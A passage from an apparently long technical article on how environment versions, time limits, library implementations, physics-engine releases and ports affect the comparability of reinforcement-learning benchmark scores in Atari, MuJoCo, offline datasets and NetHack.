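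The study's main limitation is that most results come from a single training run per game. The experiments used more than four years of computing time on one graphics processor, and the group had enough computing time for five runs on only 14 games. It chose these partly because the two agents had differed most on them in the first run. On those games, the median had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points between runs. Rainbow-IQN's lead of 0.3 points without a time limit is therefore weak evidence that it is the better agent. The effect of the time limit is more certain, because Toromanoff and colleagues compared the same training runs at different lengths of play.

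### Five implementations of one algorithm

The time limit can also differ between two researchers who believe they are running the same experiment. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared PPO implementations from five libraries: OpenAI's Baselines (the original), Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. They gave all five the same learning settings and trained each on 56 Atari games, with five trials per game, for a total of 1,400 runs.

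Agents trained with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human tester in half of their trials, while those trained with RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their library's poor results to a misleading code example.

Among the three better implementations, average scores differed significantly in nine games. Hundal and colleagues found in the code that Baselines ran on Gym, whose default time limit was longer than 108,000 frames, while the other two ran on Gymnasium, whose default was 108,000. They set the limit in Baselines to 108,000 frames and retrained it. The table shows four of the nine games.

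| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, default cap | Baselines, 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |

The new cap removed the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. Longer episodes had raised the score in Atlantis but lowered it in the two sports games. One possible reason is that a stalling agent loses fewer points if the software stops the match early. The cap also applied during training, so the agents may have learned to play differently.

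Results still differed on six games: Chopper Command, Gopher, Krull, Robotank, Video Pinball and Zaxxon. Hundal and colleagues also tested two differences in how the libraries process gradients, the signals that adjust a neural network, but neither explained the gaps. Developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later suggested two other possible causes: a difference in how value estimates were clipped, and the handling of timeouts, the problem that Pardo and colleagues had described.

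Some of the six significant results may be due to chance. Each game had its own test at the 5% level, and 56 such tests would produce about three significant results even if the implementations were identical. The gap in Chopper Command is much too large to be due to chance.

These results may also explain a disputed Atlantis score. The 2017 paper that introduced PPO reported 2,311,815 points, the highest score Toromanoff and colleagues had found in the literature. They called it almost certainly wrong because earning so much in 30 minutes seemed impossible. Baselines, the original PPO implementation, produced a similar score with Gym's longer default time limit and less than half as much with the 30-minute limit. The published score was therefore probably real but came from longer episodes, although neither study examined the 2017 runs themselves.

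Hundal and colleagues also showed that changing the implementation can reverse a finding. They used the Stable-Baselines3 version of DDPG, another learning algorithm, to repeat a 2017 study of its best settings on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. Two of the three conclusions they checked did not hold. The larger network the original study favoured was no better than a medium-sized one, and the scale of the rewards made no clear difference.

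### How many records agents have beaten

In December 2021, Fan compared published scores from a dozen leading agents with the world records for 57 games. At least 35 of the records remained unbroken, though agents developed since then may have broken more.

Fan's figures and those of Toromanoff and colleagues come from different protocols. The table gives mean scores, where 100% equals the world record.

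| Agent | Mean | Time limit | Training frames | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, as published | 24.10% | 30 minutes | 200 million | No |
| Rainbow, retrained | 17.09% | 30 minutes | 200 million | Yes |
| Rainbow, retrained | 24.54% | None | 200 million | Yes |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30.89% | None | 200 million | Yes |
| Agent57 | 125.92% | 30 minutes | 100 billion | Not listed |
| GDI-H³ | 154.27% | 30 minutes | 200 million | Not listed |

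DeepMind's Agent57 was known for beating the human tester in all 57 games, but it needed the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play in each. Fan helped develop the family of agents that includes GDI-H³. Fan used default values where the original papers did not state their settings, so some of the 30-minute caps are assumptions.

An agent can have a mean above 100% without beating most records, because a few games can dominate the mean. In James Bond, GDI-H³ scored 620,780 points against a record of 45,550, which alone adds about 24 percentage points to its mean. Fan also counts ties as broken records, including GDI-H³'s 864 points in Breakout.

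The 30-minute cap makes some records harder to break. Rainbow's Enduro score is 25% of the record with the cap and 64% without it. In Atlantis, even an agent that never loses can fall millions of points short of the record because the software stops it. Some of the 35 unbroken records may therefore reflect the length of the test more than the skill of the agents. The cap can't explain most of them, though, if later agents resemble Rainbow, whose score changed in only four games when the cap was removed.

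The GDI agents' Atlantis scores raise the same question as PPO's. Fan lists them at 3.8 million under a stated cap of 30 minutes, but the C51 team believed its own score of 841,075 was close to the maximum achievable in that time. Either the GDI agents scored more than four times as fast, or their episodes ran longer than the listed cap.

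## MuJoCo tasks from v2 to v5

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed how unreliable published results on simulated robots can be. They trained four algorithms on MuJoCo tasks, changing one factor at a time and using five random seeds for each setting.

Henderson and colleagues ran the TRPO algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Results also depended on the code, as three implementations of TRPO with the same settings finished at 1,939, 834 and 205 points on this task.

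The part of the study about environments compares four different tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-v1 | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper-v1 | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d-v1 | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer-v1 | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG ranks first in HalfCheetah and last in the other three tasks, and TRPO's rankings are the reverse. Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's results partly to how easily the robots fall. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, which does little harm in HalfCheetah but can topple the robot in Hopper and end the episode.

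A researcher who tests only on HalfCheetah can therefore choose the wrong algorithm as the best. But Henderson and colleagues used only v1 tasks, so their study can't show how much a score changes between, for example, Ant-v2 and Ant-v4.

Versions 0 and 1 of these tasks date from 2016, according to the Farama Foundation. Version 2 moved them to a newer release of MuJoCo in 2018, and version 3 let users adjust the reward and the robot. Version 4 came after Google DeepMind bought MuJoCo and made it open source, and version 5 came with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024.

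### How a walking robot earns points

The reward for Ant, described earlier, is one case of a general formula:

reward = healthy bonus + *w*₁ × forward speed − *w*₂ × sum of squared control inputs − *w*₃ × sum of squared contact forces.

The control inputs are the torques the agent chooses. Contact forces act on the robot's body parts from outside, mostly from the ground. The table lists the default settings in version 5, taken from the Farama Foundation's pages for Ant, Humanoid and Walker2D.

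| | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bonus per step | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of forward speed | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Weight of control inputs | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Weight of contact forces | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | No such cost |
| Numbers in the observation | 105 | 348 | 17 |
| Scale of the random noise at the start | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Healthy height of the torso | 0.2 to 1 m | 1 to 2 m | 0.8 to 2 m |
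| Length of a step | 0.05 s | 0.015 s | 0.008 s |

Humanoid and Walker2d episodes, like Ant's, end when the torso leaves its healthy height range or after 1,000 steps, which last only 8 seconds in Walker2d. A Walker2d episode also ends if the torso tilts by more than one radian (57 degrees).

Every observation includes joint positions and velocities, but by default it leaves out how far the robot has travelled, which encourages the agent to move the same way wherever it is. Humanoid's observations also include the mass and inertia of each body part, the motor forces and the contact forces.

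The reward weights determine what a score mainly measures. A humanoid receives 5,000 points for staying upright for a full episode, and walking at one metre per second throughout adds only 1,250. Control costs matter much more in Ant, where choosing all eight torques at random incurs an average penalty of about 1.3 points per step, more than the healthy bonus.

A respectable score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Henderson and colleagues found that the Swimmer robot could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing.

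### How the contact forces disappeared

In 2018 and 2019, Ant observed 111 numbers: 27 positions and velocities, and 84 contact forces. A change in the physics engine set all 84 to zero:

1. Up to version 1.5, MuJoCo ran a routine named `mj_rnePostConstraint` by default. It calculated the outside forces on each body and stored them in a field named `cfrc_ext`.
2. Ant read this field at every step. The field held six numbers for each of 14 bodies, one of which was the fixed world around the robot. Ant clipped each number to between −1 and 1, added all 84 to the observation and used them to calculate the contact cost.
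3. MuJoCo 2.0 stopped running the routine unless a robot model contained sensors that needed it. The models for Ant and Humanoid apparently had none.
4. The field therefore stayed at zero. Ant still returned 111 numbers, so no program crashed, but the last 84 no longer meant anything and the contact cost was always zero.

Ant-v2 and Ant-v3 kept their names because nobody had changed the environment code, but anyone who installed the new engine got a different reward function and observation.

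A GitHub user reported the zero contact forces to Gym's maintainers in June 2019 (pratikac, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*). Another user traced them to a change listed in MuJoCo's changelog and pointed out that Humanoid had the same problem. The maintainers then required the older version of MuJoCo for Gym's MuJoCo tasks, and one of them remarked that the tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

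*Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported in February 2022 that ten million random steps in Ant-v2 on MuJoCo 2.1 produced only zero contact forces. MuJoCo was free by then, and installation instructions directed users to version 2.1. Licences for older versions were also free, and the forces returned when JamesKCS installed MuJoCo 1.5.

### What the missing forces were worth

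The direct effect on Ant's score has a firm upper limit. Each of the 84 clipped values has a square of at most 1, so the contact cost per step is at most

84 × 1 × 0.0005 = 0.042 points,

or 42 points over 1,000 steps. The true loss was probably smaller. In the million random steps that JamesKCS ran on MuJoCo 1.5, 30 of the 84 values never left zero: those for the fixed world and for the first segment of each leg. The other 54 could cost an ant at most 27 points per episode. For comparison, EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* page lists a reward threshold of 6,000 for Ant. An ant that moved in exactly the same way under both engines would see its score change by less than 1% of that.

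The fault may have affected learning more than this. The ant weighs 0.91 kg, so when it stands still on four legs, each leg carries about 2.2 newtons. Because the environment clips forces at 1, the readings work much like touch sensors, with 1 for a foot that bears weight and 0 for a foot in the air. Agents trained on MuJoCo 2.0 lacked this contact information.

The remaining 27 numbers already contain most of what the agent needs. They include the height and orientation of the torso and the angle of every joint, and because the ground is flat, the agent can work out from them where its feet are. The force readings save it some calculation. One commenter on pratikac's report suggested that the task might be harder without them because the agent has less information, but an agent might even learn faster without 84 extra inputs.

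The contact cost could have reduced Humanoid's reward by more. The formula on the Farama Foundation's page caps the sum of squared forces at 10 before multiplying it by 0.0000005, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005 points per step, too little to matter. The list of settings on the same page applies the cap to the cost itself, which seems more likely to be correct. A violent impact could then subtract 10 points in one step, twice the healthy bonus, while a humanoid that walks gently would still lose very little.

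Users also disagreed about what the fault meant for published research. One asked whether results from MuJoCo 2.0 could be trusted. Another replied that comparisons across engine versions were "pointless", but that two methods tested on the same engine could still be compared. The first user then described a case this answer does not cover, in which a paper shows a new algorithm beating the old best one on MuJoCo 2.0, but the new algorithm would lose on MuJoCo 1.5. Readers would take the result for progress even though it depends on the engine.

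Such a reversal is possible, but if the algorithms are more than 42 points apart in Ant, the contact cost alone can't produce it. The algorithms would also have to differ in how well they learn from the force readings. One user complained that benchmark results differed between versions of MuJoCo, but nobody in the discussion posted scores from one algorithm trained both ways.

Others found the same zeros independently. In GitHub's *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, one user described a workaround that restored the forces and, for identical states, gave the same rewards as the old engine. Results on "Ant-v2 with MuJoCo 2.0" may therefore come from either reward function, depending on whether the researcher applied a fix.

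### The flawed experiment behind version 4

Version 4 arrived in 2022 with Gym 0.24. Its developers fixed the calculation of contact forces but left the forces out of Ant by default. Ant-v4 observations contain only 27 numbers, and the reward has no contact cost. Setting `use_contact_forces=True` restores the forces and the cost.

The developers chose this default because agents seemed to do worse when the observation included contact forces. But in their test, only the environment with those forces in the observation subtracted a contact cost from the reward, so an ant that observed the forces would have scored lower than one that moved identically without observing them. The cost could also have changed what the agents learned. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the extra observations did any harm.

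A contributor, Kallinteris-Andreas, found the mistake by comparing the code for the two rewards. In the December 2022 discussion, copied in Lightrun's *[Bug Report] MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a maintainer agreed that the original justification was "wrong" and promised to run new experiments.

A sound test would train four groups of agents, one for each combination of with or without forces in the observation and with or without the cost in the reward, and score them all by the same formula. Version 4 made this awkward because a single setting switched both features on or off. Version 5 has a separate setting for each.

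The maintainers at first wanted to keep version 4 and add a warning to its documentation, which one of them hoped would "avoid the need for a v5 environment". For the next two years, anyone who created Ant-v4 with default settings got the version without contact forces.

Default Ant-v4 has the same reward as Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 2.0, where a fault made the contact cost always zero. Ant-v3 results on MuJoCo 2.0 are therefore more comparable to Ant-v4 results than to Ant-v3 results on older engines.

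### What version 5 corrected

Version 5 restored the contact forces and fixed several other faults, some of them as old as version 2.

| Task | Before | Version 5 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | No contact forces or contact cost by default (v4) | Both included | *R*, Ω and *O* |
| Humanoid | Contact cost always zero (v4) | Cost restored | *R* |
| Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d | Healthy bonus paid even when unhealthy | Paid only while healthy | *R* |
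| Walker2d | Friction of 1.9 on the left foot, 0.9 on the right | 1.9 on both | *T* |
| Pusher | Object almost weightless | Heavier object | *T* |
| Pusher | Distance rewards based on positions before the physics step | Based on positions after it | *R* |

The change to the healthy bonus has little direct effect on scores. By default an episode ends as soon as the robot is unhealthy, so the old rule gave one extra bonus per fall, worth 1 point in Ant and Walker2d and 5 in Humanoid. A robot that stays up for the whole episode is not affected. The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports that agents learn faster under the new rule. This is plausible, because untrained robots fall often and the old rule rewarded the step on which they fell.

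The friction error in Walker2d set the right foot's friction to 0.9 and the left foot's to 1.9. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds its friction value times the load on it, so the right foot had less than half the grip of the left under the same load. Agents learned to walk with this mismatch in three versions of the task. According to the Farama Foundation, the corrected foot slides less and needs more force to move. It isn't clear whether the correction raises or lowers scores, since better grip helps a robot push off but makes it harder to drag a foot forward.

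The maintainers' announcement gives a figure for the effect of only one change. Ant and Humanoid no longer return observations that were always zero, such as the forces on the fixed world. Removing them shortened Humanoid's observation from 376 numbers to 348 and, together with similar cuts in other tasks, made training with Stable-Baselines3's PPO 5–7% faster. The speedup is probably in computing time, because constant zeros give an agent no information. The announcement gives no difference in scores for the changes to the healthy bonus and the contact cost, and refers readers to discussions on GitHub.

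### An object lighter than air

In Pusher, a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target. Episodes never terminate early and last 100 steps. The cylinder had a density of 0.00001, which in MuJoCo's usual units gives it a mass of about a hundred-thousandth of a gram. This caused no obvious trouble until MuJoCo 3.0, when the arm began to pass through the cylinder.

In GitHub's *[Question] Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, a user tested successive MuJoCo releases and found that collisions had stopped working in 3.0.0. MuJoCo's developers attributed the fault to the Pusher model, not their engine, so Pusher's maintainers had to change the cylinder. In early trials, the arm still occasionally went through the cylinder, or the cylinder moved much too slowly.

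The maintainers wanted agents to learn about as well on the new model as on the old one. Kallinteris-Andreas trained agents on several candidates and judged that one with a density of 0.01 came close enough. (This is far below the density of air, which is about 1.2 in the same units, although the documentation describes it as higher.) The user who had reported the fault also tried to train agents on modified models and got worse results than with the older software, but suspected mistakes in the training code.

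Version 5 was already public in a test release, so under Gym's versioning rule the repaired Pusher should have become version 6. The maintainers decided to change version 5 anyway, because the fault was serious and only people who had deliberately installed the test release could have used version 5. They also agreed to block Pusher-v4 from running on MuJoCo 3.

The new timing of the reward changes the score only slightly and predictably. Let *d*_t be the distance between cylinder and target after *t* steps. Over 100 steps, the old version subtracted *d*₀ + … + *d*₉₉ and the new one subtracts *d*₁ + … + *d*₁₀₀. For the same movements, the new score is therefore higher by *d*₀ − *d*₁₀₀, which is how much closer the cylinder has come to the target. This is a fraction of a metre, so the score changes by a fraction of a point. The reward for bringing the arm's tip close to the cylinder changes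 in the same way, at half the weight.

### Which scores can be compared

The Farama Foundation warns against some comparisons on its task pages, and the lists of changes rule out others.

| Comparison | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ant or Humanoid, v2 or v3: MuJoCo 1.5 and 2.0 | No | Contact forces are zero in the newer engine |
| Humanoid, v2 or v3: before and after Gym 0.21 | No | The robot model changed under the same name |
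| Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 1.5 and default Ant-v4 | No | Ant-v4 leaves out the forces and their cost |
| Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 1.5 and Ant-v4 with contact forces | Roughly | Same reward function, different engine |
| Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 2.0 and default Ant-v4 | Roughly | Same reward function, but Ant-v3 adds 84 zeros |
| Default Ant-v4 and default Ant-v5 | No | Ant-v5 includes the forces and their cost |
| Walker2d-v4 and Walker2d-v5 | No | The right foot has different friction |

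"Roughly" allows for drift between engine releases, which can affect even two runs of the same task version.

Ant's settings make it possible to undo most of the change from version 4 to version 5:

`gymnasium.make("Ant-v5", include_cfrc_ext_in_observation=False, contact_cost_weight=0)`

This ant observes the same 27 numbers as in Ant-v4 and receives the same reward, except for the extra bonus on the step when it falls. Walker2d has no setting for friction, so a researcher would have to load the old robot file through the `xml_file` setting.

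The same flexibility makes the environment's name less informative. The Farama Foundation shows how to load ANYmal, a model of a real four-legged robot, into Ant-v5 with a different healthy height and a control cost 500 times smaller. The environment is still called Ant-v5, but its scores aren't comparable to those of the standard ant. Version 5 also lets users set the frame skip, so even the standard robot can act at different rates under the same name.

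### Whether to stay on an old version

The main reason to stay on an old version is to compare with published results. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a new network design, SimbaV2, on 57 control tasks, some of them MuJoCo tasks. It compared SimbaV2 with more than ten other methods, taking scores from the original papers where possible and running the official code otherwise. Reusing scores saves a lot of computing, but it is sound only if every paper used the same task version, so a group that moves to v5 has to train all the older methods again.

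Staying on an old version does little harm to comparisons within that version. Every algorithm tested on Walker2d-v4 had the same slippery foot, so the better algorithm there will probably still be better once the foot is fixed, unless the gap is small. Averaging over many tasks also reduces the effect of a version mismatch. SimbaV2's average normalised score over 57 tasks was 0.848, against 0.818 for the best version of its predecessor. If a mismatch shifted the score on one of those tasks by 0.1, the average would move by less than 0.002. In a paper that tests on only five MuJoCo tasks, the same mismatch would move the average by 0.02.

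The older versions of the tasks are becoming harder to run. Versions 2 and 3 depend on mujoco-py, a link between Python and MuJoCo that nobody maintains any more. In June 2025 Gymnasium's maintainers moved both versions to a separate package because mujoco-py made it harder to support newer releases of Python (Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*). Version 4 is still in Gymnasium, but its Pusher task doesn't work with MuJoCo 3.

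Old versions are also a poor basis for claims about robots. The robot in Walker2d-v4 has unintentionally mismatched feet. Version 5 fixes this, but its standard robots still date from about 2012, and the Farama Foundation itself calls them unrealistic. Some researchers now test on a wider range of tasks and simulators, which makes a fault in any one simulator matter less. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, trained agents on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators and then tried their method on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

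For new work, version 5 seems the better choice if researchers also run one well-known algorithm on both versions 4 and 5. This requires only one extra set of runs and gives readers a measured difference between the versions, which the maintainers' announcement lacks. Studies that extend a series of version 4 results have good reason to keep using version 4, as long as they state the task version, the MuJoCo release and any settings they changed.

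## Same name, different software: releases, ports and the system clock

A label such as Ant-v4 identifies a task's code, but the task also depends on a physics engine, a programming interface and sometimes the computer's clock. All of these can change while the label stays the same, which is how Ant-v2 lost its contact forces. To find out how common such changes are, *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) compares releases of Gym, Gymnasium and MuJoCo on tasks with fixed labels.

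### 350 pairs of releases

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael installed each release separately, put the environment into a chosen state and sent it a fixed list of actions. Two releases that do the same calculations should then return the same numbers, down to the last bit.

The tests covered five classic-control tasks, such as CartPole and Acrobot, which are small problems with simple equations of motion. Eleven releases, from Gym 0.23.1 to Gymnasium 1.3.0, give 55 pairs of releases per task. The tests also covered three MuJoCo tasks, each in versions 4 and 5, on up to six combinations of Gymnasium and MuJoCo releases, but never compared version 4 of a task with version 5.

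| Tasks | Pairs of releases | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Five classic-control tasks | 275 | 0 |
| Reacher and InvertedPendulum | 50 | 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 25 | About 10 |

The tiny differences in the second row probably come from recompiling the physics engine. Computers store these numbers to about 16 significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A compiler that rearranges a sum can therefore change the last digit even when the physics equations stay the same.

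To check that their test could detect a difference, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also deliberately changed Acrobot. Raising the mass of its second link from 1.0 to 1.3 moved the trajectory by up to 9.7. Switching to a second set of equations, which leaves out one term, moved it by up to 10.0. Gymnasium offers those equations as an option, and selecting them doesn't change the environment's name, Acrobot-v1.

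The test covers only the transition function *T*. The experimenters chose the start states, so they couldn't have detected a change in how an environment samples them. They also didn't test how episodes end. Within this range of releases, Gym began to report termination and truncation separately, which could change what an agent learns without altering any trajectory.

Comparing releases also can't reveal an error that all of them share, such as one in Reacher. Its observation includes the arm's joint angles and the position of its fingertip relative to the target, which should agree exactly, given the lengths of the arm's links. They differ by about 6 × 10⁻⁹, far too little to affect scores, because Gymnasium reads them at slightly different points in the physics update. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found the error in all six combinations of releases by checking the geometry.

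### Rounding errors that grow

InvertedDoublePendulum is a cart with two poles hinged end to end, and its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences grow exponentially. Thirteen of its 25 pairs of releases drifted visibly apart. The differences grew roughly like this:

| Step | Difference between releases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 100 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 400 | 0.064 |

If a difference grows tenfold every *k* steps, then after *t* steps it is

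*δ*_t = *δ*₀ × 10^(*t*/*k*).

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael estimated *k* at 32.4 for one pair and 41.6 for another, using steps 50 to 400. (They describe the growth rate as constant, but the numbers in the table grow much faster at first. They rise by about seven powers of ten in the first 100 steps and by another seven in the next 300.)

A changed mass or length would show up on the first step, where these releases differed by at most one unit in the last digit. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore judge each pair of releases by its first step rather than by the end of the run, which would make it look as if the physics had changed more in this task than in any other. They also traced Reacher for 500 steps on the same pairs, and its differences never grew.

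Identical trajectories are a much stricter requirement than identical average scores. Like a new random seed, a rounding difference changes which episodes occur but probably not their average score. An agent could score differently in its first episode on two releases and still have the same average over a thousand episodes.

Small differences early in training can lead to a different final policy. If a researcher updates MuJoCo, retrains one agent with the same seed and gets a lower score, the update may have had no systematic effect. Henderson and colleagues found large differences between groups of five runs that used identical software, so even five runs on each release may not be enough to show that the update lowered the score.

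The drift in InvertedDoublePendulum may also matter less in practice than it appears to from the table. The test replayed a fixed list of actions, while an agent that can balance the poles corrects small deviations as they occur. A fixed list can't keep the poles up for long, and Gymnasium normally ends the episode when they fall, so the later steps presumably show poles swinging freely after a normal episode would have ended. Rounding matters most to people who need to replay an exact sequence, for instance to track down a bug.

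### Updates that change contacts

The test left out Ant, Hopper and the other walking robots. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's method uses equations that hold in every state to identify what has changed, and they describe tasks with many contacts as outside it. But comparing exact numbers doesn't require these equations, and they ran that comparison on five tasks that had none. They could have run it on the walking robots too, although contacts might have made the results harder to interpret.

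The omission matters because several recent changes to MuJoCo concern contacts. These come from MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026).

| Release | Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5.0 | 12 February | The contact margins of two shapes add up, where previously only the larger one counted |
| 3.7.0 | 14 April | A new way to calculate the rotation of free-floating bodies |
| 3.8.0 | 24 April | Several contact points between two convex shapes by default |
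| 3.8.1 | 11 May | Restrictions on the 3.7.0 method, which could add energy during contacts |
| 3.8.1 | 11 May | Pseudo-random order of calculation in one of the solvers |
| 3.9.0 | 27 May | A fixed seed for that order |

The contact margin is the distance at which the engine starts to push two shapes apart. If a robot's foot and the floor each have a margin of 1 cm, the engine starts to push them apart at 1 cm in releases before 3.5.0 and at 2 cm in releases since then.

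The change in 3.8.0 affects how objects rest on each other. A box on a table can rock if it has only one contact point, and several points hold it steady. MuJoCo's developers say the new default improves stability, and users can turn it off. The change applies to the engine's general method for convex shapes. Simple pairs, such as a capsule on a flat floor, have their own routines. The change therefore probably matters less for Gym's walking robots, which consist mostly of capsules, than for robots with more detailed shapes.

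The random order in MuJoCo 3.8.1 depended on the simulated time, so a robot in the same pose, given the same action, could move slightly differently at different points in an episode. Time became a hidden part of the state for anyone using that solver. The developers called this "subtle yet undesirable" and removed it 16 days later.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's newest combination used MuJoCo 3.10.0, which was released after all these changes, but Reacher and the pendulum tasks involve hardly any contact between objects. Their results are good evidence that routine updates don't change results in simple simulations. It is still unknown whether Ant-v5 scores changed during 2026.

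### Ports to faster software

A port is a new implementation of an existing environment, usually written to make it run faster. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) ports 26 of the 36 tasks it lists from the DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used collection of simulated robots. The ports run on MJX, a form of MuJoCo for graphics processors. On one such processor, PPO training runs at about 750,000 steps a second in Acrobot and 92,000 in the humanoid tasks.

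Part of this speed comes from simplifying the physics. The table lists some of the changes they made to the model files.

| Robot | Changes in the port |
|---|---|
| Cheetah | At most 4 solver iterations and 6 contact points |
| Humanoid | Physics updates of 0.005 seconds, at most 8 contact points |
| Finger | At most 2 solver iterations and 4 contact points, no collisions with one cylinder |
| Fish | No contacts |
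| Swimmer | Physics updates of 0.003 seconds, no contacts |

The solver approximates forces iteratively, so fewer iterations save time but can make the forces less accurate. A cap on contact points matters mainly when a robot touches the ground in many places, as a fallen humanoid does. Turning off contacts lets a fish or swimmer pass through solid objects, which makes no difference if it would never hit one.

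These are sensible compromises for training robots quickly, and Zakka and colleagues successfully transferred policies from their separate walking and manipulation tasks to real robots. But "humanoid-walk" in the port is a different decision process from "humanoid-walk" in the original suite, so their scores aren't comparable.

BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues (2026), in *stable-envs-v1*, tried to show that their ports match the originals. Their library covers 80 environments and draws images directly on the graphics processor, which speeds up the training of world models (networks that learn to predict what an environment will do next). They checked four tasks in three ways:

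1. They started both versions in the same state, applied the same 20 actions and compared the resulting states.
2. They drew the same state in both versions and compared the pixels.
3. They trained a world model in each version, used it to plan actions in that version and compared the success rates.

| Task | Largest error in state | Success, original | Success, port | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
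| TwoRoom | 0 | 88.7% | 88.0% | −0.7 |
| PushT | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 94.0% | 93.3% | −0.7 |
| Reacher | 0 | 80.0% | 79.3% | −0.7 |
| Cube | 0 | 74.0% | 71.3% | −2.7 |

The images were nearly identical too. The largest average difference was in Reacher, with a mean squared error of about 2.2, equivalent to a root-mean-square difference of roughly 1.5 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

The port did slightly worse in all four tasks. Every success rate in the table equals a whole number of successes out of 150, which suggests 50 episodes for each of the three evaluation seeds. If so, the port failed one more episode than the original in three tasks and four more in Cube. With 150 episodes per version, chance alone would often produce a five-point gap in Cube. The results therefore give no sign that the port is harder, though they can't rule out a real difference of a few points.

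The 20-action test is short enough to keep chaotic growth from hiding the answer, but it may end before a robot's gripper touches the cube, and simulators are most likely to differ in how they handle contact. Starting some of the tests with the gripper already touching the cube would address this.

Ports can also have ordinary bugs. According to the Farama Foundation's list of fixes, AtariVectorEnv, the ALE's fast version of its Atari games, at first ignored a random seed of zero, mishandled the end of a frame skip, and did not end an episode when a life was lost, even if the user had asked for this. The last bug would have removed, without warning, the training signal that DQN's developers had introduced.

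### Recorded data from an older environment

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on recordings of other agents or people and never acts in the environment until the final test. The recordings reflect the transition function of the environment version that produced them, but the test uses whatever version is installed at the time. If the two versions differ, an offline agent cannot adapt to the change as an agent that trains by acting can, because it first encounters the change after training has ended.

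Suppose one researcher records data from Ant-v2 with MuJoCo 1.5, and another tests an agent trained on that data with MuJoCo 2.0, which always reports contact forces as zero. The program would run normally, but an agent that had learned to use those forces would act as if its feet never touched the ground.

The most widely used offline benchmark, D4RL, dates from 2020 and relies on outdated versions of Gym and mujoco-py. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minari* that D4RL's generation settings were not stored with the data, so nobody can regenerate the recordings exactly. A changed time limit or a missing wrapper is enough to make scores incomparable, and the recordings don't show either difference.

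Minari, their library for recorded data, stores three kinds of information to prevent this:

- The environment's specification and its wrappers. One command, `recover_environment`, rebuilds the environment for testing.
- The random seed of each episode, so that the same policy can produce the same recording again.
- The required software packages, if the creator of the dataset lists them. Minari compares these with the installed packages when it rebuilds the environment.

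The package list matters even if the environment's code never changes. In a chaotic task, just recompiling the physics engine could make the same seed and policy produce a different recording. But Minari can only check for the right packages, and old packages eventually stop working on new computers.

Younis and colleagues also recreated D4RL's tasks with current software, following the original procedures. The new recordings differ from the old ones because the simulators have changed. The new recordings' names can be confusing because the "v2" in `D4RL/door/human-v2` is the version of the dataset, not the environment.

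Offline results usually use the same formula as the human-normalised score, with an expert's score in place of the human's, so they depend on which expert defines 100. Minari also has a separate set of MuJoCo recordings, whose experts earn 1.34 times as much reward as D4RL's in HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as much in Walker2d. An agent that exactly matched D4RL's expert would score 100 on D4RL's scale but about 75 in HalfCheetah and 67 in Walker2d on Minari's, ignoring the small contribution of random play. Younis and colleagues warn against comparing the two scales directly, and also against comparing the new Point Maze tasks with D4RL's older maze2d tasks, which have different goals and reference scores.

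### A full moon in NetHack

In May 2024, the researchers Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk found that a trained agent's usual score in NetHack, a dungeon-crawling computer game from the 1980s, had suddenly dropped from around 5,000 points to around 3,000. According to Ars Technica, they went back to older code and restored their earlier software, but neither helped. The score had fallen because NetHack checks the system clock and plays differently during a full moon.

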